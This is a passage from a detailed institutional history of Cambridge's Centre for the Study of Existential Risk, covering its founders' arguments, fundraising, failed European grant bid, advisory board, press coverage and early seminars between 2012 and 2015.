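Price added another argument, about scientists, to explain why Cambridge needed a new centre, because the seat-belt argument would apply equally to a danger that thousands of scientists were already studying. In the announcement he accepted that some of the ideas seemed like science fiction, but said that if there were significant risks, it was "an additional danger" for them to remain outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons".

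Embarrassment about discussing a danger makes people less likely to notice it in time. It also makes it harder to learn from experts' lack of concern. Normally this is some reassurance, but their silence is very weak evidence of safety if they have avoided the subject to protect their reputations.

The subject did cause some embarrassment. Price recalls that some staff at the Centre for Science and Policy worried that Tallinn's topic was too "way out" for their lecture series. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) also describes an early conversation in which Price told Rees that people regarded some of their issues as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project was important. Price wrote this ten years later, but it fits what he told the university in 2012, and it explains why the founders were so keen to use Cambridge's reputation to make the subject respectable.

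Price later explained the argument in terms of two kinds of mistake, using an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A hospital emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Scientists usually sort good unconventional ideas from bad ones eventually, but Price thought that with extreme risks the delay could be extremely harmful, so scientists should accept more false alarms, as the emergency room does.

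Price's other enthusiasm, cold fusion, is a useful test of this. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat at around room temperature, and most scientists dismissed it soon after it became famous in 1989. Price, who had followed the field since late 2011, argued that it was in a "reputation trap", where anyone who approaches the subject with an open mind risks sharing its bad name. Google paid for several laboratories to re-examine it, and by Price's own account their scientific results were mainly negative. An unfairly neglected subject may still yield little, and Price wrote that far more fringe proposals have failed than have been vindicated.

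### Rees and biotechnology

Rees could make his case without any of Price's three propositions. In CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), an editorial in *Science*, he warned that the misuse of existing technologies, or ones that might emerge within decades, could devastate society. He thought people in rich countries worried too much about minor hazards such as air crashes and struggled to believe that a catastrophe could arrive as unexpectedly as the financial crisis of 2008. He told the World Economic Forum (2014) that governments and corporations were "in denial" about such risks.

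Two years after the announcement, Rees still put biotechnology first. *Catastrophic Risks* (Rees, 2014), the abstract of a Harvard lecture, lists dangers from powerful technologies as "not only nuclear, but (even more) biotech", followed by advanced AI and geoengineering. The danger from biotechnology comes from people, who might release a designed microbe "by error or by terror", a phrase of Rees's that Price repeated in his essay.

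A disaster caused by engineered microbes is easier to believe in than an intelligence explosion, since diseases already kill people and biologists can already alter microbes. But it is harder to see how one would cause extinction. Even the disaster Rees had offered to bet on, with about a million deaths, would leave nearly everyone alive. Tallinn's argument depends on several disputed steps, but if they all hold, the result could easily be the end of humanity. A centre could study both risks without deciding which argument had the more serious weakness.

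The founders' concerns also overlapped more than the publicity suggested. io9 quotes Tallinn as saying that "individuals and small groups wielding powerful technologies" increasingly determined the future, and that society was bad at predicting and handling the consequences. The same argument applies to Rees's concern about microbes.

### Why the founders left natural risks aside

In his essay, Price defined existential risks, roughly, as catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technologies. He knew that an asteroid or an extreme volcanic eruption could also wipe people out. The founders set these natural risks aside because they were comparatively well studied and, arguably, comparatively minor.

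The historical record supports the second reason. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the last asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs was 65 million years ago, and that the last volcanic eruption to come close to wiping out humans was about 70,000 years ago. Humans have existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a one per cent chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk is probably much lower. Only survivors can do this calculation, which makes the risk look a little lower than it is. There is no such long record for technological risks, because people have had nuclear weapons for only some decades and had no experience of advanced AI at the time.

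The boundary between natural and technological risks is less clear in practice. A new disease may come from an animal or from a laboratory, and doctors would need many of the same vaccines and hospitals in either case. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that technology can also protect people from nature, for example by deflecting an asteroid. By the time of that interview he was CSER's executive director, and he no longer used Price's "our fault" definition. He still named technology and human damage to the planet as the centre's main interests, but his first example of an existential risk was an asteroid.

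## Seed money, a Cambridge host and a failed European bid, 2012 to 2014

After the November 2012 announcement, Price asked FHI whether the two groups could apply for research money together. FHI agreed, and came to rank the founding of the Cambridge centre among its highest priorities. It hoped CSER would produce good research. It also expected a prominent centre at Cambridge to improve the reputation of the whole subject, and thought academics as eminent as Price and Rees could influence policy and public opinion. FHI had little money to spare and mainly contributed the time of its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

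### The manager on loan from Oxford

Ó hÉigeartaigh trained as a geneticist in Dublin and moved to Oxford in September 2011 to manage a research programme on future technology. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he began working on grants and fundraising in January 2013, the month of CSER's first grant application.

CSER needed somebody like Ó hÉigeartaigh because all three founders had other jobs. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, an August 2013 post with a later discussion underneath, he explained that Price and Rees could make contacts he could not, so having them answer general emails and do the slow parts of grant applications would waste their influence. He also wanted Tallinn, who was helping to design the website, to do less of that work.

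Tallinn's donation paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, and FHI could use the money to hire part-time staff to do some of his Oxford work. Lending him out was still a real sacrifice, because FHI was short of managers. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in April 2014 that the shortage was holding back FHI's output. FHI had recently found two very good candidates for project manager but could hire only one.

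Accounts of when he started at CSER differ, mostly because he took on the job in stages:

- **January 2013:** He worked on the first joint grant application as an Oxford employee.
- **August 2013:** He became CSER's acting academic manager, for an expected six to twelve months.
- **April 2014:** He was increasing his time on CSER from 30 per cent to 80 per cent, which meant moving to Cambridge and working there four days a week. FHI kept the other 20 per cent.
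- **October 2014:** He became CSER's Executive Director.
- **April 2015:** He left FHI and joined Cambridge's staff.

The dates for his final move agree. According to his CV, his Oxford job ended in April 2015, and according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a statement for a national assessment of research, his Cambridge employment began that month. He was therefore CSER's Executive Director for about six months before Cambridge employed him. A biography on the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment website seems to date from this overlap. It describes him as Executive Director of CSER and an academic manager at FHI, and lists "consultant management" for CSER among his current roles.

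Hebden's date of November 2012 does not match any of these stages, though it could refer to Price's first approach to FHI. Carl Shulman told GiveWell in September 2013 that CSER had one employee shared with FHI. This was roughly accurate, although Oxford employed this person and CSER paid for some of his time.

A reader commenting on the August post looked forward to "the invigorating effects of competition" between the two universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that, being involved with both, he no longer knew whom to support in the annual water polo and tiddlywinks matches. The two groups had little room to compete at this stage because they shared a manager, a donor and a large grant application. Sandberg, who worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh at FHI, calls him "instrumental" in making CSER real and remembers him as the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford–Cambridge bus.

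### "A New Science of Existential Risk"

In January 2013, CSER and FHI applied jointly to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of academic research, to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta were the principal investigators, the senior academics who would be responsible for the research. Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, worked on sustainability, what one generation owes the next, and how a society can make choices when its members want different things. He joined the project through this application and later chaired CSER.

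The grant would have paid for CSER's first research programme, which was to run for five years. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to start hiring a full team in spring 2014 if the application succeeded. According to Shulman, CSER already had some potential hires lined up for when the money came.

The applicants did not name the ERC scheme in their public accounts, but it was almost certainly the Synergy Grant. The ERC gave most of its money to individual researchers, while Synergy Grants were for groups of two to four principal investigators (University of Cambridge, 2015). The project had four. The investigators could also come from different institutions, according to L24's *ERC Synergy Grants 13 frontier research projects to get 150 million*.

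The dates also fit. The University of Lincoln's *ERC Synergy Grants Guide for Applicants for 2013 Call Published* (2012) gives a deadline of 10 January 2013, and the ERC announced the winners on 18 December, when CSER was expecting its answer. Price had approached FHI only after the 25 November announcement, so FHI had less than seven weeks to help write the application.

The competition was difficult to win. The European Research Council set aside €150 million for Synergy Grants in 2013, compared with €662 million for Advanced Grants, one of its schemes for individuals. Only 13 projects shared the Synergy money, receiving an average of €11.5 million each, according to the European Commission (2013). A group could receive at most €15 million over six years. The limit was proportionally lower for shorter projects, so a five-year project could receive up to €12.5 million.

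Ó hÉigeartaigh described the sum CSER and FHI requested only as "a lot of money". In April 2014 he told Beckstead that with around £5 million CSER would do the work outlined in the large grant it had recently applied for, which may indicate the size of the request. That was about €6 million at the time, roughly half the limit for a five-year project.

But £5 million may have been only Cambridge's part. In the same conversation, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed what FHI would do with around £3 million, including a joint programme with CSER similar to the rejected proposal. If the application had included both amounts, the total would have been about £8 million, or nearly €10 million, which the scheme also allowed. These are estimates of the work's cost in 2014, so they give only a rough idea of the original request.

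### A host in Cambridge

By August 2013 the application had passed two rounds of assessment and was waiting for the third and last. Ó hÉigeartaigh now announced that Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) would host CSER, which until then had no formal place in the university. He said this made CSER's establishment official.

It is not clear what formal approval the university had given. In its later statement for the research assessment, the University of Cambridge dated the founding to November 2012, the month of the public announcement. Neither that statement nor Ó hÉigeartaigh's post mentions a vote by a governing body or a decision to create a new department.

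CSER's official start is therefore best dated to the agreement with CRASSH, which seems to have made CSER a unit within an existing research centre. The change was easy to miss from outside, and a month later Shulman told GiveWell that CSER was still "in development".

CRASSH provided logistical support, including a small part of an administrator's time. When the founders gave a public lecture together, CSER directed people to the CRASSH website for details and held the reception in the Alison Richard Building, where CRASSH has its offices. The Centre for Science and Policy, which had hosted Tallinn's lecture in 2012, offered to introduce CSER to policymakers and perhaps hold events with it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, offered help from some of its volunteers.

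None of this paid for research. Tallinn's donation had to cover the website, the founders' travel and even some of the administrative support at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh later told Hebden that people wrongly imagine you can set up a centre with famous people and "then the University just gives you money".

### The rejection

The ERC rejected the application in the final round. CSER reported that it had been "highly ranked", and Beckstead described it in his notes as nearly approved. Both descriptions come from the applicants' side and neither includes a score, but an application that had passed two rounds must have impressed some reviewers. In autumn 2013, CSER also applied to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, which ranked the application highly but did not fund it.

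Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the European bid had always been a long shot because CSER was asking for so much money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. His explanation is plausible. One winning project aimed to make the first picture of a black hole, a goal reviewers can judge far more easily than a plan to found a new science. But the ERC awarded only 13 grants across all subjects in Europe, so it must have turned down good applications in traditional disciplines too.

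The ERC was willing to fund research on the subject. In August 2015 it awarded Bostrom, one of the four investigators, a €2 million Advanced Grant, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). He was to look for a better guide to decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats than the precautionary principle, which says to avoid possible serious harm even before there is proof of it. This project was smaller, with a narrower question and a single investigator. But Bostrom was also better known by then, because his book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller in 2014, so the size of the first request may not fully explain why it failed.

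The failed application had brought in Dasgupta and produced a detailed research plan, parts of which Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to offer to foundations early in 2014. But it had also taken up most of 2013, and the research team he had hoped to hire that spring would have to wait.

### Living on donations

Tallinn's donation had kept the project going while it waited for the ERC. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits him with the "generous donation" that set up the centre, but does not state the amount. In April 2014, Ó hÉigeartaigh put the donation at £60,000 and said CSER had spent some of it.

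Ó hÉigeartaigh put Tallinn's first donation at about $100,000, roughly half the figure *Popular Science* gave for Tallinn's initial support. Ó hÉigeartaigh was managing the project when he gave this figure, so it is probably the more accurate one. The magazine may have included money Tallinn gave later.

CSER had received another £24,000, which allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to increase his hours and move to Cambridge. Beckstead's notes do not include the cost of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. If it was the same as FHI's lower figure for a researcher, £55,000 a year, going from 30 to 80 per cent of full time would have cost an extra £27,500 a year, and the £24,000 would have lasted between ten and eleven months.

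The largest sum was a recent pledge, not yet paid, of £50,000 a year to CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the payments to continue for three years.

In a notice published after the ERC's decision, CSER named two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. He had also helped establish The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to give to charities that help the very poor. Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and she had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office.

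Their money was meant to fund a year of organising events, writing grant applications, building a research network and dealing with the media. CSER did not publish how much either gave, and Beckstead's notes do not name the donors of the £24,000 or the £50,000 a year. Wage and Elenowitz may have given one or both of those sums, but there is no good way to tell.

A commenter under the August 2013 post found it strange that the founders did not pay for the work themselves or volunteer their time, and thought the result was more fighting for funds than work against the risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the founders were already giving a lot of time, and that people easily underestimate how much work it takes to set up a centre. Price and Rees were not wealthy enough to fund one. Tallinn had money, but he was also supporting FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other groups.

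Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that a centre probably looks more reputable if its money comes from outside, especially from respected academic funders, rather than from its own organisers. This helps to explain why CSER spent so much effort on applications that were unlikely to succeed. A European grant would have shown that independent reviewers took the subject seriously, which the same amount from Tallinn could not. CSER had made little progress by that standard by April 2014, since at least £60,000 of the £84,000 it had received came from one of its founders.

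The commenter also argued that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had done the most notable work on existential risk without any visible funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh could not speak for Yudkowsky, but he pointed out that the Oxford Martin School had paid for Bostrom's work. A few good papers had arguably still cost much less than a centre, but CSER was meant to create jobs for other people who wanted to work on the subject, which those papers had not done.

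### The cost of one postdoc

The promised £50,000 a year was not quite enough to pay for a postdoc. At FHI in Oxford, a researcher cost £55,000 a year, or £77,000 with travel and other extras, though Cambridge's costs may have been somewhat different.

Ó hÉigeartaigh aimed to raise another £20,000 a year. This would give CSER £70,000 a year, enough for a postdoc and most of the extras in FHI's higher figure. Over three years, the additional money would come to £60,000 and the whole post would cost £210,000.

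This was a good opportunity for a donor, because £60,000 would let CSER use £150,000 that someone else had already promised. Nearly a year and a half after the university's announcement, CSER still could not afford a single researcher.

### Three plans for three sums

Beckstead asked what CSER would do with different amounts of money. He worked for FHI and warned readers that he was likely to ask FHI and CSER easy questions. But most of the answers were figures and staff numbers, which leave less room for flattery.

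| Money | What CSER would do |
|---|---|
| £60,000 to £100,000 | Raise the promised £50,000 a year to the cost of a postdoc; hire an assistant project manager for a year, for £25,000 to £35,000; spend £10,000 to £20,000 a year on more events and travel |
| £1.5 million to £2 million | Employ a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years |
| About £5 million | Employ a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator, and do the work planned for the ERC |

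The smallest sum would not have paid for everything in its row for long. One year of all three items would cost between £55,000 and £75,000. Three years of the postdoc's extra money and the events, plus one year of the assistant, would cost between £115,000 and £155,000. A donor who gave £60,000 could pay for a researcher or for more help with organising, but hardly both. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a strong case for the organising help, because opportunities were coming up that he and Price had no time to take, and he thought an assistant would make an outsized difference.

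With £1.5 million or more, CSER could start what Ó hÉigeartaigh called a "pilot phase". At FHI's rates, the four postdocs would cost between £660,000 and £924,000 over the three years. That left a good deal for a director, whose professor's salary would be much higher than an ordinary researcher's. Finding the right director could be difficult, but Price could probably do the job for the first three years while CSER looked for somebody permanent. Ó hÉigeartaigh also had indications that smaller grants and donations would be easier to find once the pilot started.

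He expected some difficulty filling the last four or five postdoc positions under the £5 million plan.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it important to reach something close to the middle plan, with a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of postdocs. One postdoc working for a few years would be "less exciting as a test of the project". The notes contain no further explanation, but there are good reasons to agree. The founders wanted to bring together people from different disciplines, and one researcher could not show whether that worked. If the research went badly, nobody could tell whether the idea of the centre was at fault or CSER had hired the wrong person. Without a coordinator, the postdoc's contract might also end before anyone had found money for the next one.

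A single post would still have been useful, since CSER had no research programme at the time. FHI expected each researcher to publish about four papers a year, so one postdoc might have written a dozen in three years. CSER also planned for the postdoc to work with a larger existential risk project that other funders would pay for, which would make the position less isolated.

Beckstead also asked whether CSER had to get going soon to keep its prominent supporters. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that starting soon mattered, but said they knew the centre would take time, and that workshops and lectures would help in the meantime. He thought a director and a few postdocs would probably be enough to keep them involved.

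Small donations could also help pay for the middle plan. A foundation that usually covered half the cost of a project had expressed interest in CSER, and seed money and other gifts might cover the other half for the first year. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this could be the most direct way to launch the centre fully. He was also preparing a £1.5 million application, which CSER planned to submit to a major foundation in late May 2014.

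## Gaining academic respectability, 2012 to early 2015

CSER had no money for research in its first two years, but it could still try to improve its subject's reputation. The publicity of November 2012 had not helped. Price told the Associated Press that people tended to regard the danger from AI as "a flakey concern" and that he wanted to push it forward in "the respectable scientific community", as Hui reported. Over the next two days, journalists around the world turned his proposal into a story about killer robots.

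### "Terminator studies"

BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and ended by noting that the centre would launch the following year, "survival of the human race permitting". Price had called it dangerous to dismiss concerns about AI, since nobody knew how serious the risks were, but the BBC reported that the scientists thought it dangerous to dismiss concerns about "a potential robot uprising".

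Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* said top scientists would study threats from robots at a centre for "Terminator studies". It also quoted Price's worry about "intelligences that are simply indifferent to us", which is almost the opposite of the Terminator films, where the machines wage war on people. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* said the university was investigating whether killer robots might overthrow civilisation.

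A LessWrong reader counted references to the *Terminator* films in 16 stories that betterthanwell had linked to. Eight had a picture from the films and eleven mentioned them in words. Only *New Scientist* avoided them completely. Its article, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), listed robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. The 16 stories were selected from 119 that Google News had found, so the proportions are rough, but they give a fair idea of what most people first heard about CSER.

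The coverage affected how people judged the centre. Hill's *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column in a Canadian local newspaper, drew on the BBC's report, which listed the centre's subjects as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. Hill found three of these perfectly reasonable and wondered whether the fourth was "mildly paranoid" or something ruder. He was probably objecting to "artificial life", which he seems to have taken to mean robots, since the list did not mention AI by name.

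Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, explained this reaction as a "silliness heuristic". People decide from the surface of a message whether it deserves thought, and they may reject it because taking it seriously would make them look foolish. A sober argument printed under a red-eyed robot also looks silly by association. Cambridge's reputation was part of the attraction for journalists, because a staid old university studying wild threats makes a good story. The founders were counting on that reputation to make the subject respectable, and in the short run it helped produce the headlines.

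The blog listed several ways to avoid ridicule, each with a drawback. Researchers could describe their work so blandly that no newspaper would cover it, but then officials and funders might ignore it too. They could speak only to important people, but education and status do not protect anyone from the heuristic. They could play down the radical parts of their ideas, but that would remove much of the point. The best method was probably to build up slowly from one sensible claim to the next, though this might take a lifetime.

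The publicity did some good. FHI and the Singularity Institute had rarely had so much attention, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that just getting the term "existential risk" into the newspapers was a gain. In an interview for WNYC Studios, Rees said he was amazed at how positive the response had been. He was more worried about leaving the subject alone, because hardly anyone was studying these risks and "flaky scare mongers" could take them over and exaggerate them. He also pointed out that the risks journalists liked best might be the least probable, and wanted academics to work out which deserved attention.

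Ó hÉigeartaigh later gave a better reason than embarrassment for avoiding the films. He told Sergay in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* that a film needs a protagonist and a good story, which real events often lack. Anyone who starts from the Terminator will consider only a few possible disasters, and probably not the most realistic ones.

### The advisory board

CSER's main answer to the problem was to recruit famous people. "We deliberately built an advisory board", Price told Hebden in 2015, with an emphasis on people respected enough "to counter any perception of flakiness". By April 2014, adding influential advisers was part of the centre's second priority, after raising money. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead a further reason for recruiting them, which was that CSER had to be a "powerful" organisation, academically and politically, if its research was to change policy.

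The board had eight advisers in June 2012 and grew quickly. In August 2013 *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* named four prominent members, of whom only the physicist Stephen Hawking had not been on the first list. By March 2014 there were 26 advisers, including the economist Partha Dasgupta and the zoologist Robert May, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*.

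The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Peter Singer joined the advisory board next. CSER's undated *Advisory board additions* announced them together, and Russell was a member by 6 May 2014. He filled an obvious gap, since the original list had no AI researcher. He had also co-written the field's leading textbook. Singer was well known for his work on ethics and effective altruism.

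Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, joined the board later in 2014. CSER's welcome to him was also undated. In October, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* reported that he had been on the board for several months. But a 5 August item on the centre's website described Bostrom as a board member and Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk may have joined around then, although a short news item could easily have left out his membership.

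Whitehead treated the calibre of the advisers as "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken". The strategy was meant to encourage this inference, which has some merit. Scientists who lend their names to an odd-sounding project risk some ridicule, so their joining is evidence that they thought the subject worth studying. The evidence is weaker for someone like Hawking, whose reputation was secure, than for a mid-career researcher.

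But the names could not show that any particular risk was large, or that CSER's research was good, since it had not yet produced any. They were also better evidence about some dangers than others. George Church knew what synthetic biology could do and Russell knew how AI systems worked, but Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special knowledge of either field. Even Russell's expertise had limits, since, as Beckstead and Ord (2014) pointed out in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, expertise in building AI systems does not make AI researchers experts in forecasting the systems' effects on society.

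The 26 advisers' opinions were not independent, since several of them knew one another and each famous member made it safer for the next to join. A commenter on LessWrong recalled an argument that eminent academics avoid long shots and then take over a topic once it becomes fashionable. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he would be the first to toast the subject's "fashionability" if this reduced existential risk.

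Musk was an awkward addition to a board meant to keep CSER from seeming flaky. He brought enormous publicity, but in October 2014 he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with AI "we're summoning the demon". He compared developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon. Two years earlier, Practical Ethics had used summoning demons as its example of a danger too silly to investigate. CSER reported Musk's remarks on its website without distancing itself from them.

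### Lectures and meetings with officials

Until it could pay for research, CSER relied on lectures and workshops to keep its supporters involved. On 26 February 2014, the founders gave what Whitehead called the centre's first public lecture, "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", in Lady Mitchell Hall in Cambridge. Admission was free. In the University of Cambridge listing, they promised to discuss threats from technology but also described its potential benefits as "enormous". Rees was organising two workshops for senior scientists and policymakers that spring.

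CSER's best contacts with a foreign government were with Germany. According to Hebden, the German scientific attaché approached the centre in October 2013. In September 2014 CSER helped to organise a one-day meeting, where, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV, the centre's advisers met German policymakers and the heads of the main German research networks to discuss AI, biotechnology, ways to spot new risks early and possible policies.

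The organisers called the meeting "Extreme Technological Risks", a phrase CSER soon used in its grants and job advertisements. It is blander than "existential risk" and makes a weaker claim, because a technology can be extremely dangerous without threatening the whole species. No document from the time explains the choice, but civil servants would have found it easier to justify attending a meeting with this title.

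Hebden credits the meeting with leading to two more workshops. In October the British Foreign Office held a closed British-German workshop on managing risk in biotechnology, where Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke about foresight. A December workshop covered research into how influenza spreads. Hebden names its host as Volkswagen, but probably means the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder that is separate from the car company. Price noticed that his European contacts were particularly interested in biological risks, the subject closest to Rees's concerns. German officials evidently found this subject easier to take up than AI, which had brought Price and Tallinn together.

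### A page in a government report

In 2014, the UK Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport, devoted his first annual report to risk and innovation. Walport and Craig (2014) wrote the main volume, *Innovation*, and academics and people in industry wrote a second volume containing evidence. Beckstead and Ord, both from Oxford, wrote the second volume's chapter on existential risk, and Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a one-page case study to accompany the chapter.

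They chose geoengineering as their example and mentioned AI only in passing. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This was already feasible, or nearly so, and might become tempting as the climate warmed. But nobody understood the long-term effects well, and it could carry a small chance of catastrophe.

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh used the example to show what makes such decisions hard:

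- The technology affects the whole planet, so nobody can test it safely on one country first.
- People may be unable to stop once they have begun. If they suddenly stopped spraying, the delayed warming could arrive very fast.
- Once the technology exists, doing nothing is also a decision with long-term consequences.
- A single country, or even one rich person, could decide for everyone.

They thought most of this also applied to AI and synthetic biology, with one important difference. The world could leave geoengineering unused, at least for the time being, whereas companies would have strong commercial reasons to develop AI. Nobody was likely to prevent that, so the practical task was to steer it.

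This was close to the slow method Practical Ethics had recommended. A reader who would have laughed at the idea of an intelligence explosion could follow an argument about sulphate particles and then notice that it applied more widely. The case study had little official weight. The government's science office warned that the contributions did not represent the policy of any government, and the contributors had not been paid. CSER could fairly claim that officials thought its ideas worth publishing, but not that they had acted on them.

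### The influenza debate

CSER began a monthly seminar series in January 2015, and the first seminar was on a subject that eminent scientists openly disagreed about. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, in order to learn how a natural virus might cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and cause one. In October 2014 the US government suspended federal funding for such work on influenza and two other diseases until it had assessed the risks and benefits, according to the Broad Institute's *New Paradigms*.

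Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, gave the seminar on 16 January, and Derek Smith, a Cambridge professor of infectious disease informatics, responded. CRASSH's *Risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments in potentially pandemic pathogens* (2015) and the University of Cambridge's recording page of the same title (2015) both give that date. Hebden's article of 7 April wrongly places the seminar "just last month".

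Neither speaker was neutral. Lipsitch had helped found the Cambridge Working Group, which was named after Cambridge, Massachusetts, and wanted an objective assessment of these experiments. Smith had co-written one of the original bird flu studies.

Lipsitch multiplied the low chance of an accident by the number of people the resulting pandemic might kill, which could exceed a billion. He concluded that one laboratory doing this research for one year would cause at least 2,000 deaths on average, though in almost every year nobody would die. For example, if an escaped virus would kill a billion people, a chance of one in 500,000 a year gives an average of 2,000 deaths.

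Lipsitch knew the figure was uncertain. He later told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate was off by a factor of 1,000. If the estimate was 1,000 times too high, the research would still cause an average of two deaths per laboratory-year. No university would allow an ordinary experiment that it expected to kill two strangers every year, so the claim isn't absurd. But at two deaths, the argument depends much more on the research's benefits, because people accept small risks to strangers from many useful activities, including driving.

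Smith answered that the world could not do without the research. It could show which mutations mattered and how well existing vaccines would work against them. That would help governments decide whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic, for instance by stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry in China. According to the Hay Festival's *Pandemic Research and the Ethics of Creating a Deadly Flu Strain* (2015), the notice for a public talk Smith gave that year, there had been about three influenza pandemics a century for the past 300 years, and the one in 1918 killed around 50 million people.

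These numbers support Smith's case more than one might expect. If all three pandemics in a century were as bad as 1918, they would kill an average of 1.5 million people a year. A year's work in one laboratory would offset 2,000 expected deaths if it prevented one in 750 of those deaths. But most influenza pandemics have been far milder. If each of the three killed a million people, the average would be 30,000 a year, and the work would have to prevent one death in 15. The knowledge gained from one year's research could also prevent deaths in many later years.

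The judgement then depends on how useful the experiments are, the point the two sides disputed most. Supporters of the research, as Beckstead and Ord summarise them, thought it had improved vaccines and the monitoring of new outbreaks. Opponents replied that it did little for vaccines, and that monitoring was too slow to make much use of the results because samples of natural viruses were analysed so long after they were collected.

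Lipsitch also argued that other kinds of research were both safer and scientifically better. This was probably his strongest point, because if safer work could provide most of the same knowledge, the benefit of the dangerous experiments would be only the knowledge they added, and even a small risk could outweigh that. Smith could accept all of Lipsitch's figures and still disagree, but only if the experiments provided knowledge that nobody could get another way.

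CSER does not seem to have explained why it held a debate, but there were good reasons to. It employed no virologist who could have settled the matter. Biologists were also more likely to work with a centre that listened to them than with one that only called them dangerous, and Smith worked at the same university. Rees told Hebden that CSER wanted "more and better-directed technology", and Ó hÉigeartaigh said the answer was to develop things safely together, not to shout about whether somebody would destroy the world. The debate was not quite even, since Lipsitch gave the main talk and Smith replied.

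The subject was an excellent choice for a centre worried about looking flaky. The danger had nothing to do with science fiction, the speakers argued about numbers, and a government had just stopped funding the work because of the same concern. Hebden remembered excited conversations in the foyer afterwards, though there is no sign that the debate changed either speaker's mind or anyone's policy. Interest was high enough that CSER put the recording online and planned to do the same for later seminars, according to CSER's *Gain of Function Influenza Research* (2015). The next seminar, on 20 February, was a talk on AI by the researcher Murray Shanahan.

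### Puerto Rico

Two weeks before the influenza seminar, AI researchers from universities and companies had met experts in economics, law and ethics at a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation based in Boston, ran it from 2 to 5 January 2015 and did not admit the press. Tallinn, the institute and CSER provided funding and organisational support. CSER had little money, so it probably helped mainly with the organising. Price, Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh all attended.

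Afterwards many of the participants signed an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. The letter did not predict human extinction, and researchers who would never have signed such a prediction could agree that AI systems should do what people want.

CSER was closely tied to the institute that ran the conference. Tallinn, one of its five founders, and Church, a CSER adviser, spoke on a panel at its launch in May 2014, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Max Tegmark, another founder, had been advising CSER since June 2012.

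In its later statement for the national research assessment, the University of Cambridge listed the Future of Life Institute first among the organisations CSER had influenced. Its evidence was a testimonial from the institute's president, Tegmark, who was well placed to know but hardly independent.

### Who made AI risk respectable?

By April 2015 Price thought the board and the events were working. He told Hebden that AI risk had become "much more of a mainstream topic than it was two years ago" and that this was "partly thanks to CSER". Hebden did not challenge this. Her article, which the Future of Life Institute published, was friendly to the centre, and CSER (2015) thanked the institute for "an excellent piece".

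Price was right that attitudes had changed. In February 2009 about 20 leading AI researchers had met under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to discuss the effects of their work. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines, and suggested telling the public that both were unlikely. Beckstead and Ord complained that the group had given no reasons for its scepticism and had invited nobody who was worried. Six years later some of the best-known people in the field were publicly calling for safety research.

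Some AI researchers were concerned before CSER began its work. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited researchers in the field about machines able to do most human jobs. The typical answer gave an 8 per cent chance that the overall result would be extremely bad, on the scale of an existential catastrophe. Only 29 people replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole field. Still, it suggests that part of the later change was in what researchers were willing to say in public, which a respectable centre could plausibly help to change.

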